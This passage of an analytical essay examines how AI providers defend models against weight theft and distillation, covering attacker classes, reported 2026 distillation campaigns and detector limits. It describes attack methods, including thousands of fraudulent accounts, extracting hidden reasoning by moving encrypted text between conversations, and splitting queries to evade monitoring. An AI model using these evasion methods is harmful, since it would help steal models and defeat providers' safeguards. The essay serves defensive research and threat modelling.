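The paper's example of the time gained has a units error. For a 1 TB model and 1,000 Gb of traffic a day, it gives the time needed for a theft as about one day without the defence and more than 200 with it. But "Gb" means gigabits, and at eight bits to the byte, those times would be 8 days and more than 1,600. The example works if "Gb" was meant to be gigabytes.

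Even the corrected example assumes that the thief has to take all the bits. The proof represents the weights as a random string, which nobody can compress, but Brown and colleagues compressed a real model about fourteenfold with little loss. If the same compression worked on the 1 TB model, and its weights used 16 bits each, the 200 days would become about two weeks.

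## How closely known attackers match the providers

The tests described so far use hypothetical attackers. Judging by the public record, the real attackers that have taken the most from providers are other AI companies. Their accusers say these companies are good at training models and use the provider's API through thousands of accounts, without breaking into its servers. Such a company comes close to the provider in skill but falls further short in computing power, and it probably knows little about how the defences work.

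### Five classes of thief

In 2024 RAND sorted operations to steal model weights into five classes of *operational capacity* (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions in 2026 when they extended the framework to trade secrets about how to build models.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
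| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top priorities of the strongest states |

For each class of attacker, RAND describes a security level (SL) that should stop it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL3, the provider assumes that some attackers are employees and lets staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits the rate of outgoing data. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5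 eight. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024.

RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also warns that its estimates may be too low, since many state attacks never become public and states can reuse tools they have already paid for. Any comparison between states and providers therefore rests largely on judgement.

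RAND's scale measures an attacker's ability to break in, and doesn't separately measure its chips or experience of training models. An OC4 operation's budget is well below the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 and an OC5 operation's is well above it, but neither figure shows whether the attacker could train a model. A rival laboratory is also hard to place on the scale, because it could distil a model through an API without breaking in.

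### How much the distillers took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public count. It accuses three Chinese laboratories of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

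Published tests of antidistillation defences are much smaller than these campaigns. *DistillGuard* used 10,000 prompts, while MiniMax's campaign had 1,300 times as many exchanges. That ratio overstates the difference in data budget, because a coding agent can make dozens of exchanges on one task. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, was 15 times as large as the test.

In February Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that a White House memo in April described tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

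In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused three more firms: Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), puts the six firms' total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July 2026 was smaller and used each account much less. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each, and had found 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. Anthropic's totals work out at about 690 exchanges per account. A limit on each account does little to restrict the query budget of an attacker who can spread calls across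 this many accounts.

Closing accounts slows such a network but doesn't remove it. Just Security writes that within hours, new accounts had replaced those Anthropic banned. By November OpenAI was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

The calls themselves may be cheap. Suppose a reply averages 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15 (both figures are invented but realistic). MiniMax's 13 million replies would then cost $390,000, within the budget of an OC3 operation. The US agencies say the firms reduce their costs further by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A rival laboratory could therefore spend as little on access as a criminal group would, although it is far better at using the replies.

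### What a rival laboratory knows and can do

The accused firms are at least suspicious on the ladder of knowledge described earlier. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the firms check the quality of replies to detect countermeasures, and that their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A firm that runs such checks expects tampering but may not know how the provider does it. The agencies' public advisory also recommends that providers alter the replies they send to suspected distillers, so any distiller who reads it will expect altered replies.

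These firms also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot later switched to extracting and reconstructing Claude's hidden reasoning. Both cases are evidence against testing only with passive attackers. But neither shows a firm adapting to altered replies, which is a different task. In February, Anthropic was still developing safeguards that alter replies.

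Antidistillation tests normally measure a student that learns from the teacher's written solutions, but the firms also wanted other outputs. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says other distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A defence that spoils the wording of solutions might have no effect on a thief who wants grades or tasks.

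The July campaign against OpenAI targeted the model's full reasoning, which customers don't normally see. Johnson explains that the attackers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another, where the model reproduced it in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that they did not break its encryption or get into a database. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Outside researchers reported a similar one in August, so an attacker could evidently find such a flaw without inside knowledge.

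OpenAI has since tested its defences against this kind of extraction, using six AI models as attackers with only a customer's access. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). If every prompt were a separate attempt with the same chance of success, 16,000 prompts would succeed about 8,600 times at the first rate and 32 at the second. That is a large improvement against an attacker with the access seen in July, but a rival that had also hired one of the defence's designers might do better than the six models.

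OpenAI also trained copies of the same student model on either the full hidden reasoning or the summaries and answers that customers see. 新智元 reports that the students given the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests after fine-tuning. In tests by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning nearly closed a similar gap on harder problems. DeepSeek and the other accused firms routinely use reinforcement learning, so hiding the reasoning may hinder them less than OpenAI's comparison suggests.

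The best public evidence about skill and computing power concerns DeepSeek. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. That is far more than the reported cost of training GPT-4, though the leading American providers have much more computing power today.

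The US agencies also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. At the price assumed above, the exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek would have cost about $4,500. DeepSeek may have sent many more calls to other providers, and the replies may have been worth far more than they cost. Still, the figure probably leaves out much more spending on hardware than on calls.

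### How strong the accusations are

A provider can count suspicious exchanges more easily than it can prove who sent them. Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

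OpenAI disclosed less. It attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to add any "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

The accusers also compete with the accused firms. Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls on chips, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation. These interests are a reason to want confirmation from someone else, though not to think the accusers invented the traffic.

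The US agencies could have provided that confirmation, but the dates in their advisory conflict. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all appeared between July and September 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out about a month after R1.

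DeepSeek later published updated versions of both models, and the agencies may have meant those. That would explain most of the list, but not Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September, after the stated period. Either way, DeepSeek cannot have used these models to train the original R1. The list for Moonshot is also odd because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The model-by-model lists are therefore weak evidence, even if the agencies are right about the campaigns in general.

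How much distillation contributed to the finished models is harder still to establish. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' development, while Anthropic makes the milder claim that the laboratories' advances depend on it "in significant part". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for US officials' accusation that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The article appeared in July, before the agencies published their advisory.

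MiniMax is the clearest case, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the campaign's timing with the firm's public plans. Even in this case, nobody outside MiniMax knows how much the replies improved the model. Measuring this would require retraining the model without the replies, which only MiniMax could do.

This dispute affects how closely the firms match the providers. If the sceptics are right, the firms built strong models mostly through their own work, so they are about as skilled as the providers and have less need to steal. If the agencies are right, the firms are less skilled than their models suggest, and a good defence would hold them back considerably. The evidence on DeepSeek's hardware and methods seems to fit a view between these two, in which a capable laboratory distils because that is cheaper and faster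 than doing everything itself.

### Insiders

An insider can know as much about a defence as the provider does, because the insider may have built it. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups because protecting against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures differ. Insiders have much less money and hacking expertise than criminal groups, but some, such as senior researchers, start with extensive access.

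RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical.

A person with access to a leading model needs little else to leak it, as the known cases show. RAND counts one such leak for certain and perhaps a second, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Nobody could undo either leak. Meta had shared its model's weights with approved researchers, and within days the weights were circulating online. Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so whoever leaked them didn't need a computing cluster, skill at training models or knowledge of any defence.

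Knowledge of a defence can leak even if no files are stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for their study of trade secrets, and the experts saw human sources as the greatest threat. They considered former employees one of the routes open to every class of attacker, including OC1. Small, simple ideas are the hardest to protect, because one person can remember them or pass them on in a conversation.

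The central formula of antidistillation sampling, for example, takes up one line, so an engineer at the provider could memorise it. The weights of the provider's proxy model would be much harder to take. If a rival laboratory hired this engineer, the two together would come close to matching the provider. Neither Anthropic nor Johnson mentions help from an insider in describing the 2026 campaigns, so this combination is plausible but undocumented.

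### Attackers of ordinary companies

All these cases involve a few leading AI companies. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out what an attacker could reach at other companies. They recruited respondents through social media, online communities and personal contacts between April and July 2023. In an anonymous questionnaire, they asked whether outsiders could see the training data, the model and its outputs, and how many queries outsiders could send. About a third of the respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and about half had models in production.

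In 44.5% of cases, outsiders could see the model's outputs. In 35.3%, they could also send queries, which most model-stealing attacks require. In 4.1%, they could also access the model itself, so they had no need to steal it.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that survey respondents allowed with the number that published attacks use. Of 40 papers on model stealing, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of the others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. From this and similar results for other attacks, they conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

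By their figures, an attack that needs 100 queries would be possible against about 29% of the respondents' models, and one that needs 100,000 against about 17%. Requiring a thousand times as many queries therefore rules out fewer than half of the possible targets, because so many of the accessible models have no query limit. About a fifth of the respondents did not answer this question, so the percentages are rough.

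The survey measured access, the only thing the definition of a matched attacker leaves open. It did not measure how skilled real attackers are or what they know about defences. The results also have little bearing on a provider that sells its model's replies by the million. A test with 100,000 queries would be far too pessimistic for a company whose model answers at most 50 queries from outsiders, but it would have been too small to represent even DeepSeek's campaign against Anthropic.

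### Five attackers compared

The table compares five kinds of attacker with a leading provider. Entries marked E are based on documented cases, counts or published estimates, some of which come from the accusers. Entries marked J are based on judgement, including that of RAND's experts.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence | Skill at training models | Computing power and data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
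| Opportunist (OC1 or OC2) | Public information only (J) | Can fine-tune a free model (J) | Up to about $10,000 to spend (J) | Public API, where the company offers one (E) |
| Criminal group (OC3) | Public information and whatever it can steal (J) | Low, since its skill is in break-ins (J) | Up to about $1 million to spend (J) | API, stolen passwords, perhaps a server (J) |
| Insider (OC3) | Up to the provider's own (J) | Up to the provider's own (J) | Little outside work (J) | Sometimes the weights themselves (E) |
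| Rival laboratory | Suspects that providers alter replies (E) | Close to the provider's (E) | Large, but less than the provider's (E) | Public API through thousands of accounts (E) |
| State (OC4 or OC5) | Could get it by spying (J) | Probably depends on laboratories in its own country (J) | Possibly more than the provider's (J) | Perhaps the server that holds the weights (J) |

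## Arguments for and against the assumption as a default

Of the five kinds of attacker just compared, only the rival laboratory and the state come close to the provider in several respects. A provider that tests every defence against an attacker as capable as itself is therefore preparing for a fairly rare kind of theft. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm such a theft would do and what the provider gives up to guard against it.

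### A hundred attempts in a year

Suppose a provider faces 100 attempted thefts a year and can choose between two defences. The figures are invented, and the losses could be in millions of dollars. The loss from an attacker as capable as the provider is a variable, $L$.

| Attackers | Loss from each success | A blocks | B blocks | Expected loss with A | Expected loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
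| 90 unskilled | 1 | 95% | 60% | 4.5 | 36 |
| 9 skilled | 10 | 50% | 60% | 45 | 36 |
| 1 matched | $L$ | 0% | 60% | $L$ | $0.4L$ |
| Total | | | | $49.5+L$ | $72+0.4L$ |

The totals are equal when $L$ is 37.5. A is the better defence below that value, and B is better above it. With no defence the loss would be $180+L$, so A saves 130.5 a year whatever $L$ is. But a tester who tried both defences only against the matched attacker would see A block nothing, and would call it worthless at every value of $L$.

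The frequency of matched attempts matters as much as their cost. If $m$ occur each year, B is better when $mL$ is more than 37.5. With $L$ at 1,000, B is better even if there is only one matched attempt every 26 years.

### What caution buys

Nobody knows $m$ or $L$ precisely, and the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the provider chooses B and no matched attacker ever comes, it loses 22.5 a year more than it would have with A. If it chooses A and a matched attacker takes something worth 500, it loses 277.5 more than it would have with B, and this figure has no upper limit.

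Testing a defence against a matched attacker also indicates how well it would hold up against weaker ones. An attacker with all of a weaker attacker's abilities, and the same access and goal, should succeed at least as often. So if a defence blocks 60% of matched attempts, it should block at least 60% of attempts by weaker attackers. A test against weak attackers gives no such assurance about strong ones, and relying on it could overstate the protection. Libon and colleagues argue that a defence with overstated protection can set a provider back further than having none, because people base legal strategy and regulation on it and stop looking for something better.

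If $L$ could be arbitrarily large, this reasoning would justify a defence at any price. The sums above also leave out the defences' running costs. If B costs 60 a year more than A in slower replies and lost customers, the break-even value of $L$ rises from 37.5 to 137.5. The provider pays that 60 every year, whether or not the matched attacker appears. It therefore needs at least a rough ceiling on $L$. For commercial losses, it could use the revenue it expects from the model, but I doubt that anyone has a comparable figure for misuse of a stolen model.

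Some losses are also permanent. A provider that underestimates a distiller can change its defence later and lose only what has already leaked, but it can't take back stolen weights. One counterargument is that models quickly become outdated. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that OpenAI licensed exclusively to Microsoft, by its account for $1 billion. A year later the open-source community had reproduced much of the model's capability and released it for free. If everyone will soon have an equally good model, the theft harms the provider only until then.

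That answer works better for lost sales than for misuse, because a copy that would help somebody make a weapon is just as helpful after a better model comes out. According to Libon and colleagues, providers also describe distillation as a national-security risk, because the copies may lack the original's safeguards.

Defences tend to stay in use long after the test that justified them, and attackers improve in the meantime. In February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by three laboratories. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that a few months later Anthropic accused Alibaba alone of 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. Skill also spreads, because researchers publish their attacks and AI models can carry some of them out. The six AI models that OpenAI used as mock attackers succeeded in more than half of their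 attempts against GPT-6 Astra.

A small shift of this kind can change which defence is better. If one in ten of the unskilled attackers in the example became skilled, the expected losses would be $94.05+L$ with A and $104.4+0.4L$ with B. The break-even value of $L$ would fall from 37.5 to 17.25, even though the matched attacker had not changed.

However, a provider can repeat its tests as attackers improve. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model every quarter, so that attacks built for the old version stop working on the new one. A provider that also reviews its defences every quarter has to anticipate only a few months of attackers' progress. Repeating the tests doesn't protect replies that customers have already received or weights that the provider has already published, because the provider can't change either.

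A capable thief can also pass the model on. Suppose the matched attacker strikes at the start of the year and publishes what it took, so that the other 99 no longer have to get past any defence. With A, the year's loss is then $180+L$, the same as with no defence. With B, the matched attacker fails 60% of the time, and the expected loss is

$$0.6\times 72+0.4\times(180+L)=115.2+0.4L$$

B is now better at every value of $L$, and A really is worthless, just as the test against the matched attacker suggested.

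Not every thief would publish a stolen model, since a firm that copies one to compete with its maker has a reason to keep it private. A distilled model is also only an imitation of the original. But DeepSeek, one of the accused firms, released the weights of its R1 model, so a provider can't rely on rivals to keep what they take private.

### What caution costs

Most attackers fall far short of what is possible. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly guess or use simple tricks. They quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who thinks the mathematics of a clever attack takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common trace. On this view, a provider that rejects A because a perfect attacker could beat it gives up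 130.5 a year over a theoretical weakness.

However, the number of attackers can be a misleading measure of the threat. In the example, nine skilled attackers would cause as much loss as ninety unskilled ones if nobody stopped them, and skilled firms carried out the largest thefts on the public record. Apruzzese and colleagues also accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, while companies can reasonably deal with common threats first. They acknowledge that some real attackers may use sophisticated methods without anyone being able to prove it.

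A provider may be able to use both defences. If A and B work independently, using both reduces the expected loss to $19.8+0.4L$. Adding A to B saves 52.2 a year, though A does nothing against the matched attacker. The test is therefore a poor reason to remove A, even though A shouldn't be credited with stopping such an attacker.

Another cost falls on honest users, since many defences affect every reply and few users are thieves. Raff and colleagues put this into a formula for classifiers that attackers try to fool. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the resistant model handles an attack like any other input. If an attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, resistance breaks even when

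$$z=a\,p$$

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, resistance to attacks can improve its overall accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies do without such resistance.

The recommendation depends heavily on the cost of an attack. They acknowledge that it may exceed the cost of an ordinary mistake by orders of magnitude. If it is $c$ times as high, the same reasoning gives

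$$z=\frac{a\,p\,c}{1-p+p\,c}$$

The acceptable loss of accuracy is then 8.7 points for $c=10$ and about 48 points for $c=100$. The formula doesn't apply directly to distillation, because a single stolen reply does almost no harm and the damage comes from the whole campaign. A provider would have to compare yearly totals instead. Rare attacks would still justify a heavy burden on everyone else only if they were very harmful.

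A provider could reduce the burden by altering replies only for suspected thieves. The few honest customers it suspected would then get worse replies without knowing why.

The assumption can also make defences hard to compare. If an attacker as capable as the provider eventually beats them all, they all score zero, and a defence that takes a year to beat looks no better than one that takes an afternoon. Testers can avoid this by measuring how much time and money the attacker needs, as well as whether it succeeds.

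Testing against a stronger attacker doesn't always make defences harder to compare. When Allouah and colleagues let the student model choose what to learn from, antidistillation sampling no longer outperformed product-of-experts. That made the choice between them easier, because product-of-experts took much less compute to run. But this attacker only reweighted replies it already had, and was far weaker than one as capable as the provider. Nobody seems to have tested whether the two defences would perform differently against an attacker that strong.

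Finally, the assumption can lead defenders to focus on the wrong route of attack. Raff and colleagues discuss attacks that alter a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses the patient. Anyone with enough access to do this unnoticed could more easily change the patient's written record. Malware writers have little need for machine learning, because ready-made tools can disguise their code from antivirus programs. In the July campaign against OpenAI, the operators manipulated the model into revealing its protected reasoning instead of attacking the encryption.

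The strong encryption may still have been useful, since the operators may have looked for another way in because it was too hard to break. A route can seem unlikely only because a defence already blocks it. The mistake is to give the mock attacker great skill and then tell it which route to take. A capable attacker who is free to choose will normally take the easiest route, so a test that allows this should find the same weak points as a real thief.

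### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, raises a deeper objection. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that one is secure, since the attack that breaks it may come tomorrow. Now consider the claim that some measure is *necessary* for security. If $Y$ is the set of systems that will never suffer a breach and $X$ is the set of systems that use the measure, the claim is that $Y$ lies inside $X$. Only one thing could refute it:

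$$\text{a system } s \text{ with } s\in Y \text{ and } s\notin X$$

Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so nobody can refute the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security. Herley used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't disprove the claim that a password needs to be longer, because someone may still guess his.

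Each new attack is therefore a reason to add a security measure, but no evidence, not even years without an attack, is accepted as a reason to remove one. Herley's main example is password advice. Each piece of advice protects against some attack, but nobody can follow all of it. Someone who used a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

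Assuming that attackers are as capable as the provider can also lead to defences being added but never removed. Herley argues that an attack can disprove an assumption about what attackers *cannot* do, but nothing can disprove an assumption about what they *can* do. The assumption of equal capability is of the second kind. If a provider slows down every reply because of it and sees no theft, the defence may have worked, or such an attacker may never have existed. Vaguer conditions are worse. Herley singles out "a sufficiently motivated attacker", since one can always say that past attackers weren't motivated enough.

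An unnecessary precaution matters more when its burden recurs. Herley is fairly relaxed about one that takes effort only once, such as a formal proof, but not about one that takes human effort every day. By this standard, antidistillation sampling, which roughly triples the time needed to write a reply, needs much better evidence than a watermark that takes a tenth of a second to add.

Herley's objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to claims that a defence is *sufficient*. The claim that a defence holds against an attacker with the provider's skill and 60,000 calls can turn out to be false, and testing it with a strong mock attacker is the obvious way to find out. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) builds a philosophy of security on this idea, proposing that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do and Lakatos thought mathematical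 theorems do. A test against an attacker as capable as the provider is a search for counterexamples. But a provider makes the kind of claim Herley criticises if it insists that a defence must survive such an attacker to be worth having.

Herley also suggests solving this by stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Testers can check for that difference directly by giving the same mock attacker a defended model and an undefended one. If the attacker does equally well against both, the defence has failed under those conditions.

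Such a test can't show whether a matched attacker will ever come. Herley points out that a prediction with no time limit can never be proved wrong, so it helps to add one. The prediction "A matched attacker will try to distil this model within two years" can be proved wrong, provided that the provider would notice the attempt. A provider that recorded such predictions would slowly learn whether it was being too cautious.

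### When the assumption is reasonable

The example leads to a simple condition. Let $b$ be the extra share of matched attempts that the stronger defence blocks. Let $K$ be the yearly price of choosing it, including running costs, the burden on users and any weaker attackers that the alternative would have stopped. The stronger defence is worth having when

$$m\,b\,L\;>\;K$$

In the example, $m$ is 1, $b$ is 0.6 and $K$ is 22.5. Assuming a matched attacker is a reasonable default when a rough estimate puts the left side well above the right, but a bad one when $m$ or $L$ is close to zero.

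For a leading provider, $m$ is no longer close to zero. Raff and colleagues (2025) called model theft "problematically unrealistic" because a thief could build a model more easily than steal one and would always stay behind the original. In their example of machine translation, the published attack copied one pair of languages, and copying a service with more than 100 languages would mean repeating it over 5,000 times.

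A general language model handles all of those languages, and much else, through a single API. The 2026 campaigns suggest that several capable firms now consider copying worthwhile, and NSA, CISA and FBI report that these firms are alert to countermeasures. This part of the paper is now out of date, though its advice may still suit an ordinary company.

Raff and colleagues do see a need for resistant models when a break-in has already exposed the model or its data, and when the product runs on customers' machines, where attackers can take it apart. Their example is the antivirus program Cylance. Outsiders worked out which files it was built to trust, and could then make malicious files look harmless by adding text from the trusted ones.

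An attacker has unlimited time to work on published weights or a model on a customer's device, and the provider can't easily replace a defence once it has shipped. A defence that stays in use for years also has to withstand later attackers, who will probably be more capable than the early ones. In these cases I would assume a strong attacker even if none has appeared yet.

A low $K$ can justify the assumption on its own. If the stronger defence costs almost nothing and doesn't bother users, the provider hardly needs to estimate $m$.

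A weaker attacker is the better test when the result against a matched one is already known. For example, a matched attacker could always build a comparable model itself, so a test of whether a defence keeps the attacker from ever having one would be more informative against a firm that could afford to steal the model but not to build one. Weak attackers can also screen out defences that fail even against them, as paraphrasing did in *DistillGuard*.

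Companies with little to steal should usually start with common attackers. Grosse and colleagues found that all six kinds of attack they studied were possible against at least some of their respondents' models. But an outsider with full access to the model could have carried out an evasion attack, which alters an input to fool the model, in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% for an outsider without full access. A typical company in this survey would therefore learn more by testing against an outsider without full access.

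### Different answers for knowledge, skill, computing power and access

A provider can accept some parts of the matched-attacker assumption and reject others. The case for assuming full *knowledge* of the defence is the strongest, because it requires little more than an explanation from the tester and knowledge leaks easily. In March 2026 a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed two defences. As Libon and colleagues describe them, one inserted made-up tool descriptions into users' sessions, and the other summarised the model's reasoning between its uses of tools. Anyone who read about the leak then knew what to look for, even with no more skill or computing power than before. The main exception is a defence that the provider intends only to cause delay, because the test then needs to measure how long an uninformed attacker takes.

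*Skill* is much more expensive to supply, because it takes the time of people who could be doing other work. This cost is also easy to overlook. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% never mentioned cost, and many of those that tried to measure it left out human time and expertise. I think a provider should still use the best people it can spare to test a leading model, because the known thieves of such models train good models themselves. A competent engineer with a week and the published attacks is probably enough for a model that interests only opportunists.

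Assuming that an attacker has as much *computing power and data* as the provider is usually the wrong default. If the thief wants to save money, the largest budget worth testing against is somewhat below the cost of building a comparable model. A state that wants a particular model, perhaps to study its weaknesses, might spend more.

A provider has least need to guess about *access*, at least for customers, because it decides what its own API accepts and returns. Libon and colleagues recommend testing a defence behind the API it will be used with, and testing it again whenever that API changes. Giving the attacker more access than this can make a test meaningless, as when an antidistillation defence is tested against someone who can already read the weights. For upload limits, however, it is right to assume an attacker who already controls the server, because the limits exist to stop that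 attacker.

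## How the assumption changes the choice of defence

Most defences against model theft work because the thief lacks something or fears something. A provider that assumes an attacker as capable as itself can't rely on the attacker lacking skill, money or knowledge of the method, so it needs to know which of its defences depend on that.

### The weakness behind each defence

| Weakness of the attacker | Defences that rely on it | Result against a matched attacker |
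|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the method | Secretly altered replies, secret detection rules | They fail if they depend on anything except a replaceable key |
| Lacks skill | Antidistillation sampling, summarised reasoning | They lose most of their effect |
| Lacks money | Puzzles, locked weights, higher prices | They make theft dearer, up to the cost of building |
| Needs many accounts | Identity checks, usage limits, detection of linked accounts | Depends on how many accounts the attacker can get |
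| Fears being traced | Fingerprints, ownership tests | Depends on whether the attacker can erase the evidence and who could punish it |

The definition of a matched attacker doesn't cover how many accounts the attacker can open or whether a lawsuit would hurt it. Defences that rely on limited accounts or fear of lawsuits may therefore still work against such an attacker, and testers have to state both conditions separately. The table leaves out upload limits because they cap how much any intruder can copy, regardless of the intruder's weaknesses.

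### Watching accounts

A distiller needs many accounts because providers limit each account's usage and ban accounts that behave oddly. Older detectors examine one account at a time. PRADA, for example, raises an alarm when the differences between an account's requests follow an unusual pattern. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested PRADA on a small model that reads handwritten digits. PRADA caught a single attacking account but detected nothing when the attacker split the same number of requests among 400 accounts, because no account sent enough requests for the test to run.

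Pooling the requests from all the accounts restored detection, and every alarm was correct. When the attacker then hid its requests among ordinary ones, which made up 99% of the traffic, only about one alarm in a hundred was correct, no better than if the detector had flagged every request. But the ordinary requests made the attack about 100 times as large, which would be expensive at a language model's prices. They also came from the attacker's own accounts, so the result doesn't show how many honest customers the detector would wrongly flag.

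Honest customers make detection harder because groups of them also behave alike. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chatbot conversations and looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual prompts. On data not used to design them, the detectors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When ordinary prompts made up half of each campaign, the best detector still caught it in 50 to 96% of weeks. But honest groups testing the model on a standard set of mathematics problems set off one detector about as often as distillers did.

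Better software can't fully solve this problem. Suppose an honest group that looks exactly like a campaign appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$. Then for any detector that uses only the prompts,

$$P(\text{campaign caught})\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such a group appears in one week in ten, a provider that accepts a false alarm in one week in a hundred will catch at most 10% of these campaigns.

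How well a thief can imitate honest customers depends largely on its data. In Khilar's tests, a small student model gained 10.4 points on GSM8K from 3,000 openly mathematical prompts. The best campaign that escaped every detector gained 4.4 points, or 42% as much, because few prompts both looked ordinary and were useful. A matched attacker would have as many real customers' prompts to choose from as the provider has, so it would probably lose less of that gain by avoiding detection.

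Companies that resell access already have a steady supply of genuine prompts. Khilar cites a campaign, reported by Anthropic in September, that forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. Khilar did not simulate such a reseller, and calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall". In the main tests, campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts monitored, a far larger share than at a large provider. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable.

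Providers can also link accounts using evidence other than prompts. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's campaign. NSA, CISA and FBI advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing activity across companies. The amount of use alone is weak evidence. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a simulation in which a distilling account has about four sessions a day and a heavy honest user about five. The distiller's requests are more regular and repetitive, but an attacker who knew the provider looked for this could vary them.

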